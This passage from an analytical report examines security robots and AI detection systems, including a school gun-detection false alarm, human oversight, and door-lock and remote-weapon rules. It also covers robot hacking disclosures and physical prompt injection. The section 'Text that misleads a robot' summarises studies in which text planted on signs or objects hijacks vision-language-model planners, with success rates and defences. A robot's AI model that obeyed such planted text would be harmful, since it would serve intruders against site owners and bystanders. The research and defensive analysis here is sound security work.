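But if real intrusions happened once a year, almost every intruder on the screen would be fictional. Operators might start to assume that a convincing intruder is probably a test and take longer to call the guards. The site could reduce this risk by measuring how quickly operators respond and by sometimes sending people to pose as intruders. Unlike fictional images, those exercises would also test whether the call reached the guards and whether they went to the right place.

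### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

Officials published the times of the main steps in a false alarm at a school in Maryland. Operators of airports and data centres seldom release such a record, so the case is useful here even though a school is not critical infrastructure.

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with teammates after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. The school's cameras used Omnilert, software that looks for guns in video. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline:

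| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the police search, but the official timeline puts it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Allen told WMAR-2 News that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

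People at Omnilert had checked the image before the school system's reviewers saw it. A company spokesperson told CBS News (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*) that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had "verified and forwarded" it within seconds. The school system's reviewers recognized the alarm as false and cancelled it, but the principal later acted on it.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how this happened. According to The Banner, five people in the school system and ten in the police department received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school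 grounds.

The critical failure therefore came after the reviewers cancelled the alarm. The original picture remained available without an unmistakable sign that the alarm was over. The principal was supposed to receive alerts only for information but could still reach the police by another route, and the precinct handled the call as a new report. At least one police employee, the liaison who had helped to cancel the alert, already knew it was false, but the police still responded.

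In a lawsuit filed on 17 November 2026, Allen and three other students blame Omnilert, the school authorities and the police. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the students allege in the complaint that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer. Their lawyer says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the Inspector General says the principal had not noticed it. No court has decided the claims yet. The school system needs clearer rules about who may call the police if the principal knowingly overrode the reviewers, but mainly needs a better display if the principal missed the cancellation.

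The Inspector General recommended that everyone view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of text messages, that the school system review how many people receive them, and that staff and police train twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police in November 2025. Using the app most directly addresses the missed message, if the app shows the cancellation on the picture itself. Dispatchers could also check an alert's status before sending officers.

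According to the complaint, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. But the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required the school system to notify the police, so a 90% rating did not mean a 90% chance of a gun. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false alarms a day, or about 4,400 a year. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of these, the police would respond to about four a year. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High School in response to another Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

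Allen is Black, and his family believes racial bias played a part. The Inspector General found no evidence of bias, noting that the software analyzes moving objects and does not consider race. That describes how the software is meant to work, but finding out whether its false alarms affect different groups equally would require comparing error rates across groups, as NIST does for face recognition.

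### Does requiring human oversight fix a poor system?

The EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. The policies also do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to correct it. If something goes wrong, that person may take the blame instead of those who chose the system.

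The Baltimore County case partly supports him. After the incident, the superintendent said the program had worked as intended by sending an alert for people to check. Omnilert later said the case showed "exactly why human review matters". Both statements treat a very high share of false alarms as acceptable because people review them. But the reviewers corrected this false alarm within two minutes, so the case does not show that human review is useless.

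In January 2025, according to CBS News, Omnilert failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School, so reviewers had no alarm to review.

Green proposes that agencies show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. Defenders of human oversight can answer that it would work if people were better trained, made their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and had their overrides recorded. The evidence for these remedies varies.

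Training helps people find threats. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved with computer-based training, with the largest gains in roughly the first 50 hours. But the study tested how well screeners recognised threats in images, not whether they could resist a machine's wrong advice. In Baltimore County, officials told the Inspector General that administrators had been trained before the system went live, but investigators could not verify this because they received no attendance records.

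**An independent first judgement** is one a person makes before seeing the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested 199 people on decisions about meals, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Designs that made people think for themselves first, such as asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced overreliance compared with explaining the AI's advice, but participants liked them least. Independent judgements could be valuable at a checkpoint, because people and software in the Chinese baggage study each found hundreds of banned items that the other missed.

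Having people judge an image before they see the machine's conclusion is hard to combine with alarms, because the alarm itself reveals that conclusion. When people view only the bags that trigger an alarm, they never form an independent judgement on most bags. A patrol operator could look at the picture before seeing the machine's label and frame, but if this added ten seconds to an average assessment of 45 seconds, the share of late alarms with 20 robots would rise from 37% to about 53%.

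Override rates show how often people reject the machine's advice, but not whether they were right. At the site with 105 false alarms for each real one, an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would override 100% of them and be right 99% of the time, while an operator who judged every alarm correctly would override 99%.

Testers can tell these operators apart by planting cases whose correct answers they know. TIP already does this for threats in bags, and there is evidence that its scores reflect screeners' ability. To measure automation bias, an airport would also need to plant weapons that the software failed to flag and false alarms on harmless bags. It could then count how often screeners corrected each kind of mistake and compare the results with those of the software working alone.

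## What the machine does before a person answers

An operator can correct a machine only after opening its alarm. In the earlier queue example, with 20 robots and one operator, the average alarm waits 45 seconds before the operator opens it. In that time the machine could film a person, follow them, shout at them or keep a gate shut. The designer has to decide in advance which of these the machine may do by itself and what should happen if nobody ever answers.

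### From recording to force

The table lists eight actions roughly in order of how hard they are to undo. The last column gives reasonable defaults, not legal requirements.

| Action | What waiting can cost | What a wrong action can cost | If no operator responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Evidence | Some privacy | Keep recording and delete on schedule |
| Follow | Losing sight of an intruder | Unease, and a gap elsewhere on the route | Follow for a few minutes, then resume the patrol |
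| Light or speak | A chance to scare an intruder off | Annoyance or a fright | Warn once or twice, then stop |
| Call for help | Minutes of response time | A wasted trip, or injury if the responders are armed | Alert a second operator, then a guard on site |
| Hold a bag | A weapon on an aircraft | A delay or a missed flight | Keep the bag and call a supervisor |
| Keep a gate shut | An intruder inside | A queue, or a worker stuck outside | Keep it shut, but open it for an evacuation |
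| Lock a door | An intruder in the next room | Someone trapped in a fire | Let people out |
| Use force | A completed attack | Injury or death | Do nothing |

Calling for help can be harder to undo than its place in the table suggests, because once a call has passed to another organisation, cancelling the original alarm may not stop the response. In Baltimore County, the first police officer reached Taki Allen 17 minutes after reviewers had cancelled the alarm.

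Some locks already have a default for when nobody responds. Delayed-egress locks hold a door shut for 15 or 30 seconds after someone tries to leave, giving staff time to respond, and then release it even if nobody has come (iDigHardware, 2023). They release immediately if the fire alarm sounds or the power fails.

A time limit suits actions that restrict people, because a mistake does more harm the longer the restriction lasts. It would be a poor rule for flagged bags, because if a checkpoint released them after five minutes without an answer, someone could get a weapon through by arriving when the screeners were busy.

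### The cost of acting first

Whether a machine should act before a person answers depends on how many of its alarms are false. Acting first is worthwhile if:

loss avoided per real alarm > false alarms per real alarm × cost of each wrong action

Suppose a false spoken warning costs $5 in annoyance, and warning a real intruder immediately saves the site $2,000 on average compared with waiting for the operator. With the detector that raises 105 false alarms for each real one, the false warnings cost 105 × $5 = $525 per real alarm, so the robot should speak at once. At the site with one intrusion a year, the same detector raises about 3,800 false alarms for each real one. The false warnings there would cost about $19,000 per real alarm, so the robot should wait for the operator or use a higher alarm threshold.

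Suppose the machine could fire a weapon and each wrongful injury costs $1 million. Firing at every alarm would cause $105 million of harm for each real intruder, far more than the $50,000 the site was assumed to save by detecting one.

At a nuclear plant, though, sabotage could cost more than $105 million. On these numbers, the formula could favour a machine that shot 105 innocent people to stop one saboteur. Almost nobody would accept that, but the formula can't account for the objection because it treats injuries as acceptable whenever the sabotage prevented would have cost more.

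Firing at once is also a bad choice on cost alone if a person can check first. If an operator wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, the harm to innocent people would fall from $105 million to $105,000 per real intruder. Waiting for a person means that 37% of answers in the queue example come too late, but a second operator or a stronger door can reduce that share without anyone being shot by mistake.

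### Do robots observe and humans decide?

An opinion article in the American publication Observer claims that wherever security robots work, "robots observe, humans decide". It also claims that the robot dogs at American data centres "do not make a single decision on their own".

The claim is well supported where force is concerned. According to Observer, police in Nottinghamshire, England, are testing a robot dog that goes first into armed sieges and hostage scenes, while officers make every decision about force. In the data-centre accounts from Ghost Robotics and Boston Dynamics customers, staff also handle the response.

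In Atlanta, the security company Undaunted runs four-legged robots at apartment complexes, car parks and construction sites, and human operators speak through them. Its chief executive, Bryan Dinner, says "there is a person on the other side of every robot". IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* describes a video in which a voice from a robot tells two suspected car thieves to get back, and they run off. A human operator can judge whether someone is breaking into a car or has lost their keys, which software might get wrong. The article's evidence that the robots cut crime is weaker. A property manager and a tenant describe fewer problems, but the article gives no crime figures.

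Other robots act before a person approves. Strike Robotics designed its humanoid to approach and challenge an intruder by itself. Observer's own examples include a robot in Wuhu, China, that goes beyond observing by directing traffic.

The claim that a person makes the final decision is weakest when a machine raises no alarm. If software clears a bag and no screener views the image, the software has made the final decision. So has a patrol robot that films an intruder, fails to detect that a person is there and drives on.

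An automated gate also acts when it stays shut. At a staffed border crossing, a closed gate merely refers the traveller to an officer, who then decides. But if a factory gate rejects a worker's face at three in the morning and nobody answers the intercom, the worker stays outside. In the Las Vegas trial, automated doors let passengers out after the body scanner cleared them, so a machine also decided who could leave.

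In the published accounts, people decide whom to search, arrest or use force against, but machines often decide who gets a person's attention and sometimes who may pass.

### Locked doors in a power cut

The designer of an electric lock, like the designer of a border gate, must choose whether it opens in a power cut (*fail-safe*) or stays locked (*fail-secure*). American building rules generally put escape first. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Electric Locks Should Be Tied Into the Fire System*, the Life Safety Code, NFPA 101, requires doors to unlock in the direction of escape when the part of the access system that locks them loses power. The trade association DASMA explains that a fire alarm must also unlock them, and that they must stay unlocked until someone manually resets the alarm system.

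The words "in the direction of escape" resolve much of the conflict, because a door can let people out while keeping others from coming in. The lock maker Allegion describes doors that stay latched against anyone outside but let anyone inside leave by pushing a bar, with or without power. Magnetic locks, by contrast, hold the door with an electromagnet, so a power cut releases it in both directions unless the door also has a mechanical latch.

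Software can fail even when the power is on. The International Code Council's *Doors in the means of egress* describes doors that unlock when a sensor detects someone approaching from inside. These doors must also have a manual release, such as a push button, that cuts power to the lock directly, so someone trapped by a faulty sensor can get out without waiting for the control system or an operator.

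In an emergency, doors may need to let people in as well as out. Someone who escapes into a stairwell may find smoke below and need to go back in on another floor, so Allegion recommends fail-safe hardware for stairwell doors that provide re-entry. At a nuclear plant, staff may need to get into a locked room to shut the reactor down safely.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Assurance of Safety and Safeguards During an Emergency* (1977) describes a plant where the reactor shut down and the electric locks on all vital areas failed when outside power was lost. Operators had to wait for a guard with the one key immediately available. Meanwhile, three employees could not get out. One of their two doors had a failed electric lock, the other needed a master key they didn't have, and hot water blocked the stairs. They telephoned for help, and a guard let them out.

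The plant's drawings showed that the locks had backup power, but nobody had connected the control console to it. The commission therefore included regular tests in its remedy, as well as uninterruptible power and keys held by people who knew when to use them. The commission did not accept fail-safe locks as a simple answer, because a lock that fails open does not provide the security the rules require.

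In a later failure at the Surry plant in Virginia, a burst pipe soaked a card reader about 50 feet away with water and steam, so key cards no longer opened the plant's doors. Backup power would not have prevented this. One operator was briefly trapped in a stairway. Staff opened the control room doors and posted guards there, and the plant later installed override switches, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety*.

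In 1995 the commission estimated how likely such a failure was to stop operators from preventing reactor damage. For the worst accident sequence it considered, it multiplied a 1% chance that the card readers would fail, a 1% chance that no override would work and a 12% chance that operators could not break through the doors in time:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.000012, or about one in 83,000

The 1% chance of card-reader failure came from a single failure among 138 incidents in which fire-protection equipment had gone off. The multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent, although one steam leak could both ruin a card reader and block the person bringing the key. Even so, the conclusion that costly changes were unnecessary was robust, because the commission found that even a combined probability of 1%, more than 800 times its estimate, would fall short of its threshold for requiring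 them. The calculation covered damage to the reactor and left out the danger to a worker stuck behind a door.

Current American reactor rules treat people and vehicles differently. A person may need to leave a building within seconds, while a lorry can usually wait. The eCFR requires emergency exits to have alarms and locks that still let people leave promptly. Vehicle barriers need backup power or a manual mechanism so that staff can move them into the blocking position during a power cut.

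### Who fires a remote weapon

The clearest rules requiring a machine to wait for a person apply to guns. In 2005, the American government announced remotely operated weapons for the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Guards aim and fire them from a control room, using cameras. Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites* states that a person commands each weapon and that, for safety, two people must operate the system. It doesn't explain how the two divide the decision to fire.

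The Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008) requires that a remotely operated weapon not fire "except upon command of a human operator". The operator must give three separate commands to enable, arm and fire it, and no single fault may produce two of them. At least one command must use its own hard-wired circuit, which cuts the power close to the trigger.

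The standard also requires the weapon's safeties to engage if it loses power or its connection, or if an operator gives up control. They must stay on when the connection returns. If delays in the connection become dangerous, the system must cancel late commands, treat the delay as a lost connection or otherwise make the weapon safe.

A sensor may automatically turn the gun towards a possible intruder, but only with the safeties on. The machine can therefore determine where the operator looks first, but it can't fire. One operator may control several weapons but must choose each target individually, and so judges only one person at a time.

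The rules protect very well against a gun firing by accident, but much less well against an operator deliberately firing at the wrong person. A manager at Sandia argues that operators decide better because they are out of danger and under less stress. That is plausible, but the results Sandia describes cover shooting accuracy and delaying attackers, not telling attackers from staff.

The standard is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding, and it treats a two-person enable as optional. Sandia National Laboratories' newer page, *Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)*, advertises "One Operator, Multiple Weapons". The slogan may describe a different arrangement from the one at Y-12, but it shows that each site chooses whether to use two-person control. The Department of Energy's *PJS to Revise DOE STD-1047-2008* proposes updating the standard for newer technology.

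Commercial reactors may also adopt remote weapons. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) reported modelling them for the Riverbend and Monticello power plants, and the laboratory's *Advanced Security Technologies* lists plans to help deploy them at one or more sites. Neither document reports an installation. The reactor rules in the eCFR require sites to train armed guards to use deadly force when they reasonably believe it necessary to defend themselves or others, or when the law otherwise allows it. A guard firing a remote weapon would have to form that belief from a camera image.

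Military policy on armed machines is less absolute than the 2008 standard. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive on autonomy in weapons added review steps but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive therefore doesn't guarantee that every future military sentry gun will require a person to fire it.

### Blame for a decision made in seconds

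Requiring a person to decide also affects who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the public often blames the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

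One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also put up with recurring problems in a clogged pipe rather than shut the reactor down. Early headlines still blamed human error.

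The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, were in a position closer to that of an alarm operator. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they misunderstood what was happening. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that certification counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot appears to have malfunctioned.

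A robot supplier could make the same defence. Suppose an alarm arrives 90 seconds before the guards must leave, but the operator is still assessing an alarm from another robot and opens the new one after 100 seconds. The supplier can show that the machine raised the alarm in time and can use the log to show that the operator was late. Someone would have to look beyond the log to find that a manager had assigned 20 robots to one person.

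Elish chose a few well-known accidents, so her cases can't show how often operators take undeserved blame, and she writes about public perception rather than legal liability. Operators can also be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was apparently looking down. But the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and an automatic braking system that might have prevented the crash was disabled. Blaming the driver alone would leave those faults in place.

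The public does not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An intrusion at an airport or power plant would probably be news the same day, before anyone had examined the software or the staffing.

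A site can help make investigations fairer by logging how many alarms were waiting, what the operator's screen showed and how much time was left when the operator opened the alarm. The log should also record "nobody answered" separately from "operator approved". Otherwise, if a machine acts unless someone objects within 30 seconds, the log could show that an operator agreed to something they never saw.

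## Tampering, hacking and deception

The accidents and breakdowns described so far were unintentional. Most service robots, such as those that deliver parcels, face little else because few people gain anything when they fail. A security robot also faces people who want it to fail and can choose when to interfere with it.

This makes ordinary reliability figures a poor guide. The robot with 96.2% availability in the earlier example is out of order about 4% of the time, which is also the chance that an intruder arriving at a random moment will find it broken. That chance rises to 100% if the intruder can disable the robot at will.

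Attackers can damage or block the robot, cut off its radio or positioning signals, take over its software, or mislead its sensors.

### Damage and obstruction

Most public evidence of physical attacks comes from robots that work on pavements. Lautier, in *Les robots de livraison se font tabasser en pleine rue*, reports 1,600 acts of vandalism in 80,000 deliveries by Kiwibot robots at Berkeley, California, or one for every 50 deliveries. A patrol robot inside a fence meets far fewer people, but an intruder has a stronger motive to attack it than a passer-by does.

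In 2026 two people attacked robots that the company Daxbot was using to survey pavements in Hollister, California. According to CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks*, a cyclist knocked one robot onto its side. In a separate incident, a man struck a robot, then hit a second one that was recording him and poured what police believed was beer over it. Daxbot reported both incidents, and police identified two men as suspects after arresting them over unrelated matters.

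The second robot's recording was useful because it didn't depend on the first robot still working. A fixed camera could do the same job at a guarded site. But a recording does not restore the patrol. An intruder may also be able to stop a robot without damaging it, by blocking its path, and control room staff may mistake this for an ordinary delay.

### Lost signals and lost control

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the signal a robot needs. A spoofer sends false positioning signals, so the receiver calculates the wrong location. Drones and outdoor robots that navigate by satellite are most exposed, because satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground. An indoor robot that navigates by laser can still find its way if its radio link is jammed, but its alarms stop reaching the operator, who may be unable to tell jamming from poor coverage.

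The closest documented case in a patrol robot involves a security flaw rather than jamming. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the Vision 60, which guards the perimeter at a few American data centres. An attacker on the local network can disconnect the operator's controller and keep the operator from regaining control. In the control room, this could at first look like a lost signal, but the robot would still be receiving commands from the attacker.

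A second flaw lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network view its camera feeds, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in, so an intruder could end the patrol.

The 2026 advisory and INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), published nine months earlier, list no fixes. The earlier advisory describes a critical flaw that let an attacker imitate the operator's control tablet over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. Ghost Robotics may have fixed some of these problems since, and INCIBE lists none of the flaws as exploited. But both advisories describe missing login checks, a basic and well-understood weakness.

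### The Unitree disclosures

Unitree is a Chinese maker of relatively cheap four-legged and humanoid robots. In 2025, security researchers disclosed a backdoor, or hidden route for remote access, in its older Go1 robot dog. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree replied that newer models, such as the Go2 and its humanoids, had a more secure design and were unaffected. Unitree also said, according to Pandaily, that hackers had illegally obtained the management keys to an outside cloud service that the Go1 used.

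On 20 September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a different flaw in Unitree's newer models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot through the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw was also "wormable", meaning that one infected robot could infect others nearby without human help.

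The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, it announced it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris worried about Nottinghamshire Police, whose robot dog was a Go2. He said he had tried to warn the force before publishing but received no reply.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a Unitree G1 robot sent information about its sensors and services to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. Unitree says its robots work offline by default and, once a user connects them, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. The two accounts conflict on both what the robot sends and whether the user has consented. A site could check what its own robot sends by recording the network traffic,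 though only for data it could decrypt.

Unitree handled the next disclosure better. In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme showed that he could combine several flaws to take over a G1 from Bluetooth range. One was in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Unitree added the missing check within about two months and paid Laflamme a reward. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. He had tested the attack's spread between robots on only two machines in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a real fleet.

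Unitree's long list of known flaws does not prove that its robots are less secure than others. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics, says researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are available and affordable. He and his co-authors describe the G1's security design as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey that compares six platforms, found that one robot had no disclosed flaws but also no published independent audit. A buyer can't tell from a lack of disclosed flaws whether a robot is secure or whether nobody has examined it.

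Fixes are also less common for robot flaws than for flaws in other software. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a public database in which 127 of 255 robot flaws (49.8%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the remaining 128 may have undocumented fixes.

### Text that misleads a robot

Some newer robots use a vision-language model to describe what they see or plan their movements. These models also process any writing in the picture and can treat it as an instruction, a weakness researchers call physical prompt injection. A detector that only spots people cannot follow written instructions, though an intruder may be able to hide from it in other ways.

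Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested an attack that places misleading text on ordinary objects such as paper bags and posters. The target was a ground vehicle that sent camera images to a server, where a model chose each movement. They tested it in an office, on one floor of a building and on an outdoor road, without access to the vehicle's software or its user's request. The attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of navigation trials, depending on which of six models controlled the vehicle.

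Distance made a large difference. Averaged across the six models, the results were:

| Distance from the text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 93% |
| 2 metres | 90% |
| 3 metres | 77% |
| 4 metres | 60% |
| 5 metres | 23% |

The low success rate at five metres gives little protection to a moving robot, which at 1.5 metres per second goes from five metres away to one metre away in under three seconds. Viewing angle may help more. In physical tests by Ling and colleagues, the attack's average success rate fell from about 92% head-on to 15% at 60 degrees, although they call it "highly robust" to changes in angle.

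In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used software to optimise the wording and appearance of misleading signs. Their attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of trials when a simulated drone was tracking objects, 81.8% in simulated driving and 72.8% in simulated emergency landings. On a real robotic vehicle, they report a success rate of at least 87%. In one driving example, a sign worked only after the researchers changed its colours, with the wording unchanged. A site that tried one sign on its robot and saw no effect would therefore learn very little about whether other signs would work.

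A broader test found much lower rates. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) covers 5,670 trials of robot planning with text in the workspace. Attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. In Ling's physical test, the rate against GPT-4o was 95%. The tasks differed, and Ling and colleagues selected wording and positions likely to work, whereas the lower figure averages 20 attacks of different kinds. A well-prepared intruder would use the best attack available, so the average probably understates the risk they pose.

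GPT-4o often withstood the attacks because it didn't notice the text, while Gemini more often rejected the text in its written reasoning. If a model is protected mainly by failing to notice text, improving its vision could make it easier to mislead. Developers have since released newer models, and these studies can't show how a robot using one of them would behave.

None of the three studies tested a commercial patrol robot, so no manufacturer had a product to correct, but the researchers tested defences themselves. In the 5,670-trial study, three simple measures cut successful attacks by 75% to 100%. Ling and colleagues found that covering all text in the picture before the model processes it worked best, but this also stops the robot from reading useful signs. Covering only suspicious words preserves more useful text but misses attacks that use ordinary language.

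*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a robot arm. The unprotected system planned to move a toy despite a handwritten warning that its paint was wet. In another test, it refused a legitimate task because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". A filter that tries to separate relevant warnings from irrelevant text got both cases right, but two successes are too few to estimate its error rate reliably. A patrol robot would likewise have to distinguish a genuine "high voltage" sign from one that an intruder had taped up.

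Misleading text could also prevent an alarm without changing the robot's route. If a sign led the university robot's captioning model to describe a break-in as maintenance work, the system might classify the scene as clear, and nobody would check the picture.

### When the guard becomes the risk

A hacked patrol robot can help an intruder, whereas a broken one leaves a gap in coverage. A patrol robot carries cameras and often microphones, stores a map of the site, and may hold network passwords or credentials that open doors. Staff are also used to seeing the robot in places where they would challenge a stranger.

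An intruder with access to the fleet's software would know where every robot was, an advantage that the attacking program had in Ward and colleagues' simulations. Access could also defeat a random schedule, because the intruder could read it in advance and pick a gap.

The attacker could also suppress alarms or use the robot to reach other computers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1 a potential "trojan horse" and show that software running on it could prepare attacks on outside systems, including the manufacturer's cloud service. People nearby may also be in danger. Laflamme warns that an attacker could disable collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 90 pounds.

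If two identical robots cover the same yard, one can normally make up for the other's breakdown. But a hacker can use a flaw they share to disable both at once, so the second robot adds much less protection against hacking than against worn-out motors.

### Defences and their limits

**Separate networks.** Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to switch off Bluetooth. Isolation makes it harder for a hacker who takes over the robot to reach the site's door controls or office computers. But it doesn't protect the robot from someone already on the same network, and the 2026 Vision 60 flaws can be exploited from there. The robot also has to send out video and alarms, and a remote monitoring centre needs a connection from outside. The 2025 Vision 60 advisory says that someone who can touch the robot could connect equipment to its unprotected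 ports.

Signed updates stop an attacker from passing off altered software as official. The manufacturer attaches a digital signature to each update, and the robot installs it only if the signature is valid. Signing doesn't help if the official software has a flaw, as Unitree's did, or if the buyer distrusts the manufacturer. An attacker who already controls the robot may also be able to block a fix. Makris warned that malicious software on a Unitree robot could secretly prevent new firmware from installing.

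**Least access.** Each robot should have only the permissions its work requires. For example, its door credential might open only the four doors on its route, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and its account might be allowed to send video to the server but not retrieve other robots' recordings. Shark's robot vacuums had too much access. A researcher found that the digital certificate from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region, and he took control of a second vacuum that he owned. The maker fixed the permissions on its servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install. Limiting permissions can't fully protect a patrol robot, because it needs its cameras, its map and access to some doors to do its job, and anyone who hijacks it gets those too.

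A hardware safety stop, such as the bumper cut-off on the STRANDS robots, can work even if an attacker controls the main software. It must be fully separate from that software, so an emergency stop that an operator triggers through the robot's ordinary web page does not qualify. The circuit protects bystanders but not the site, because an intruder may want the robot to stop.

**Treating silence as an alarm.** The robot sends a short signal every few seconds, and the control room receives an alarm if the signals stop. This catches jamming and destruction, because both cut off the robot's reports. However, the wait reduces the operator's time to respond. If the system waits for 30 seconds of silence before raising the alarm, an operator who had 90 seconds to respond has 60 left.

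A shorter wait produces more false alarms from ordinary dropouts. If each of the 20 robots in the earlier queue example lost contact once every two hours, the operator would receive ten extra alarms an hour, and the share of late answers would rise from 37% to 47%. A general network fault would set off all 20 alarms at once. Most importantly, a hacked robot can keep sending normal signals. To detect this, the site needs evidence from another source, such as a fixed camera that confirms the robot's reported position.

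### Restrictions on foreign-made robots

The broadest American restriction took effect on 28 July 2026, when the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, unless the Department of War exempts them. The category includes humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous wheeled robots. The law firm Fenwick explains that new devices on the list cannot receive the authorisation required for import, marketing or sale in the United States.

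The rule depends on where a company makes the robot, so it also covers robots made in allied countries and those American companies make abroad. It does not order sites to remove robots they already own. Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that devices authorised before 28 July may be exempt, so some older foreign models could remain on sale. Foreign-made drones have been on the same list since December 2025, with several exceptions.

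Congress has considered further limits. The American Security Robotics Act, which senators announced in March 2026, would ban federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from China and other designated adversaries. It would also cover contractors and federal grants, but not private buyers, according to Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*. In July, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would ban military use of Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026). A House subcommittee also held a hearing that month on the GUARD Act, which is meant to keep Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure (Prokerala, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*, 2026).

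Supporters of these measures argue that a foreign government could collect data through connected robots or take control of them. Checking the software once would not remove that risk, because the manufacturer can change it later with an update. But where a robot is made is a poor guide to whether it has ordinary security flaws. The Vision 60, from an American company, let people on its internal network take control without a password. A power plant that replaced a Chinese robot with an American one would still need to test the replacement.

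China is also requiring exporters to have licences for certain legged robots, joints and related software from 29 December 2026. The performance thresholds include a speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour and stable operation above 55°C or below −30°C, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*. Many patrol robots move far more slowly, but a site that owns a Chinese robot, or a Western one with Chinese joints, should check whether spare parts will still be available.

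## Testing, standards and law

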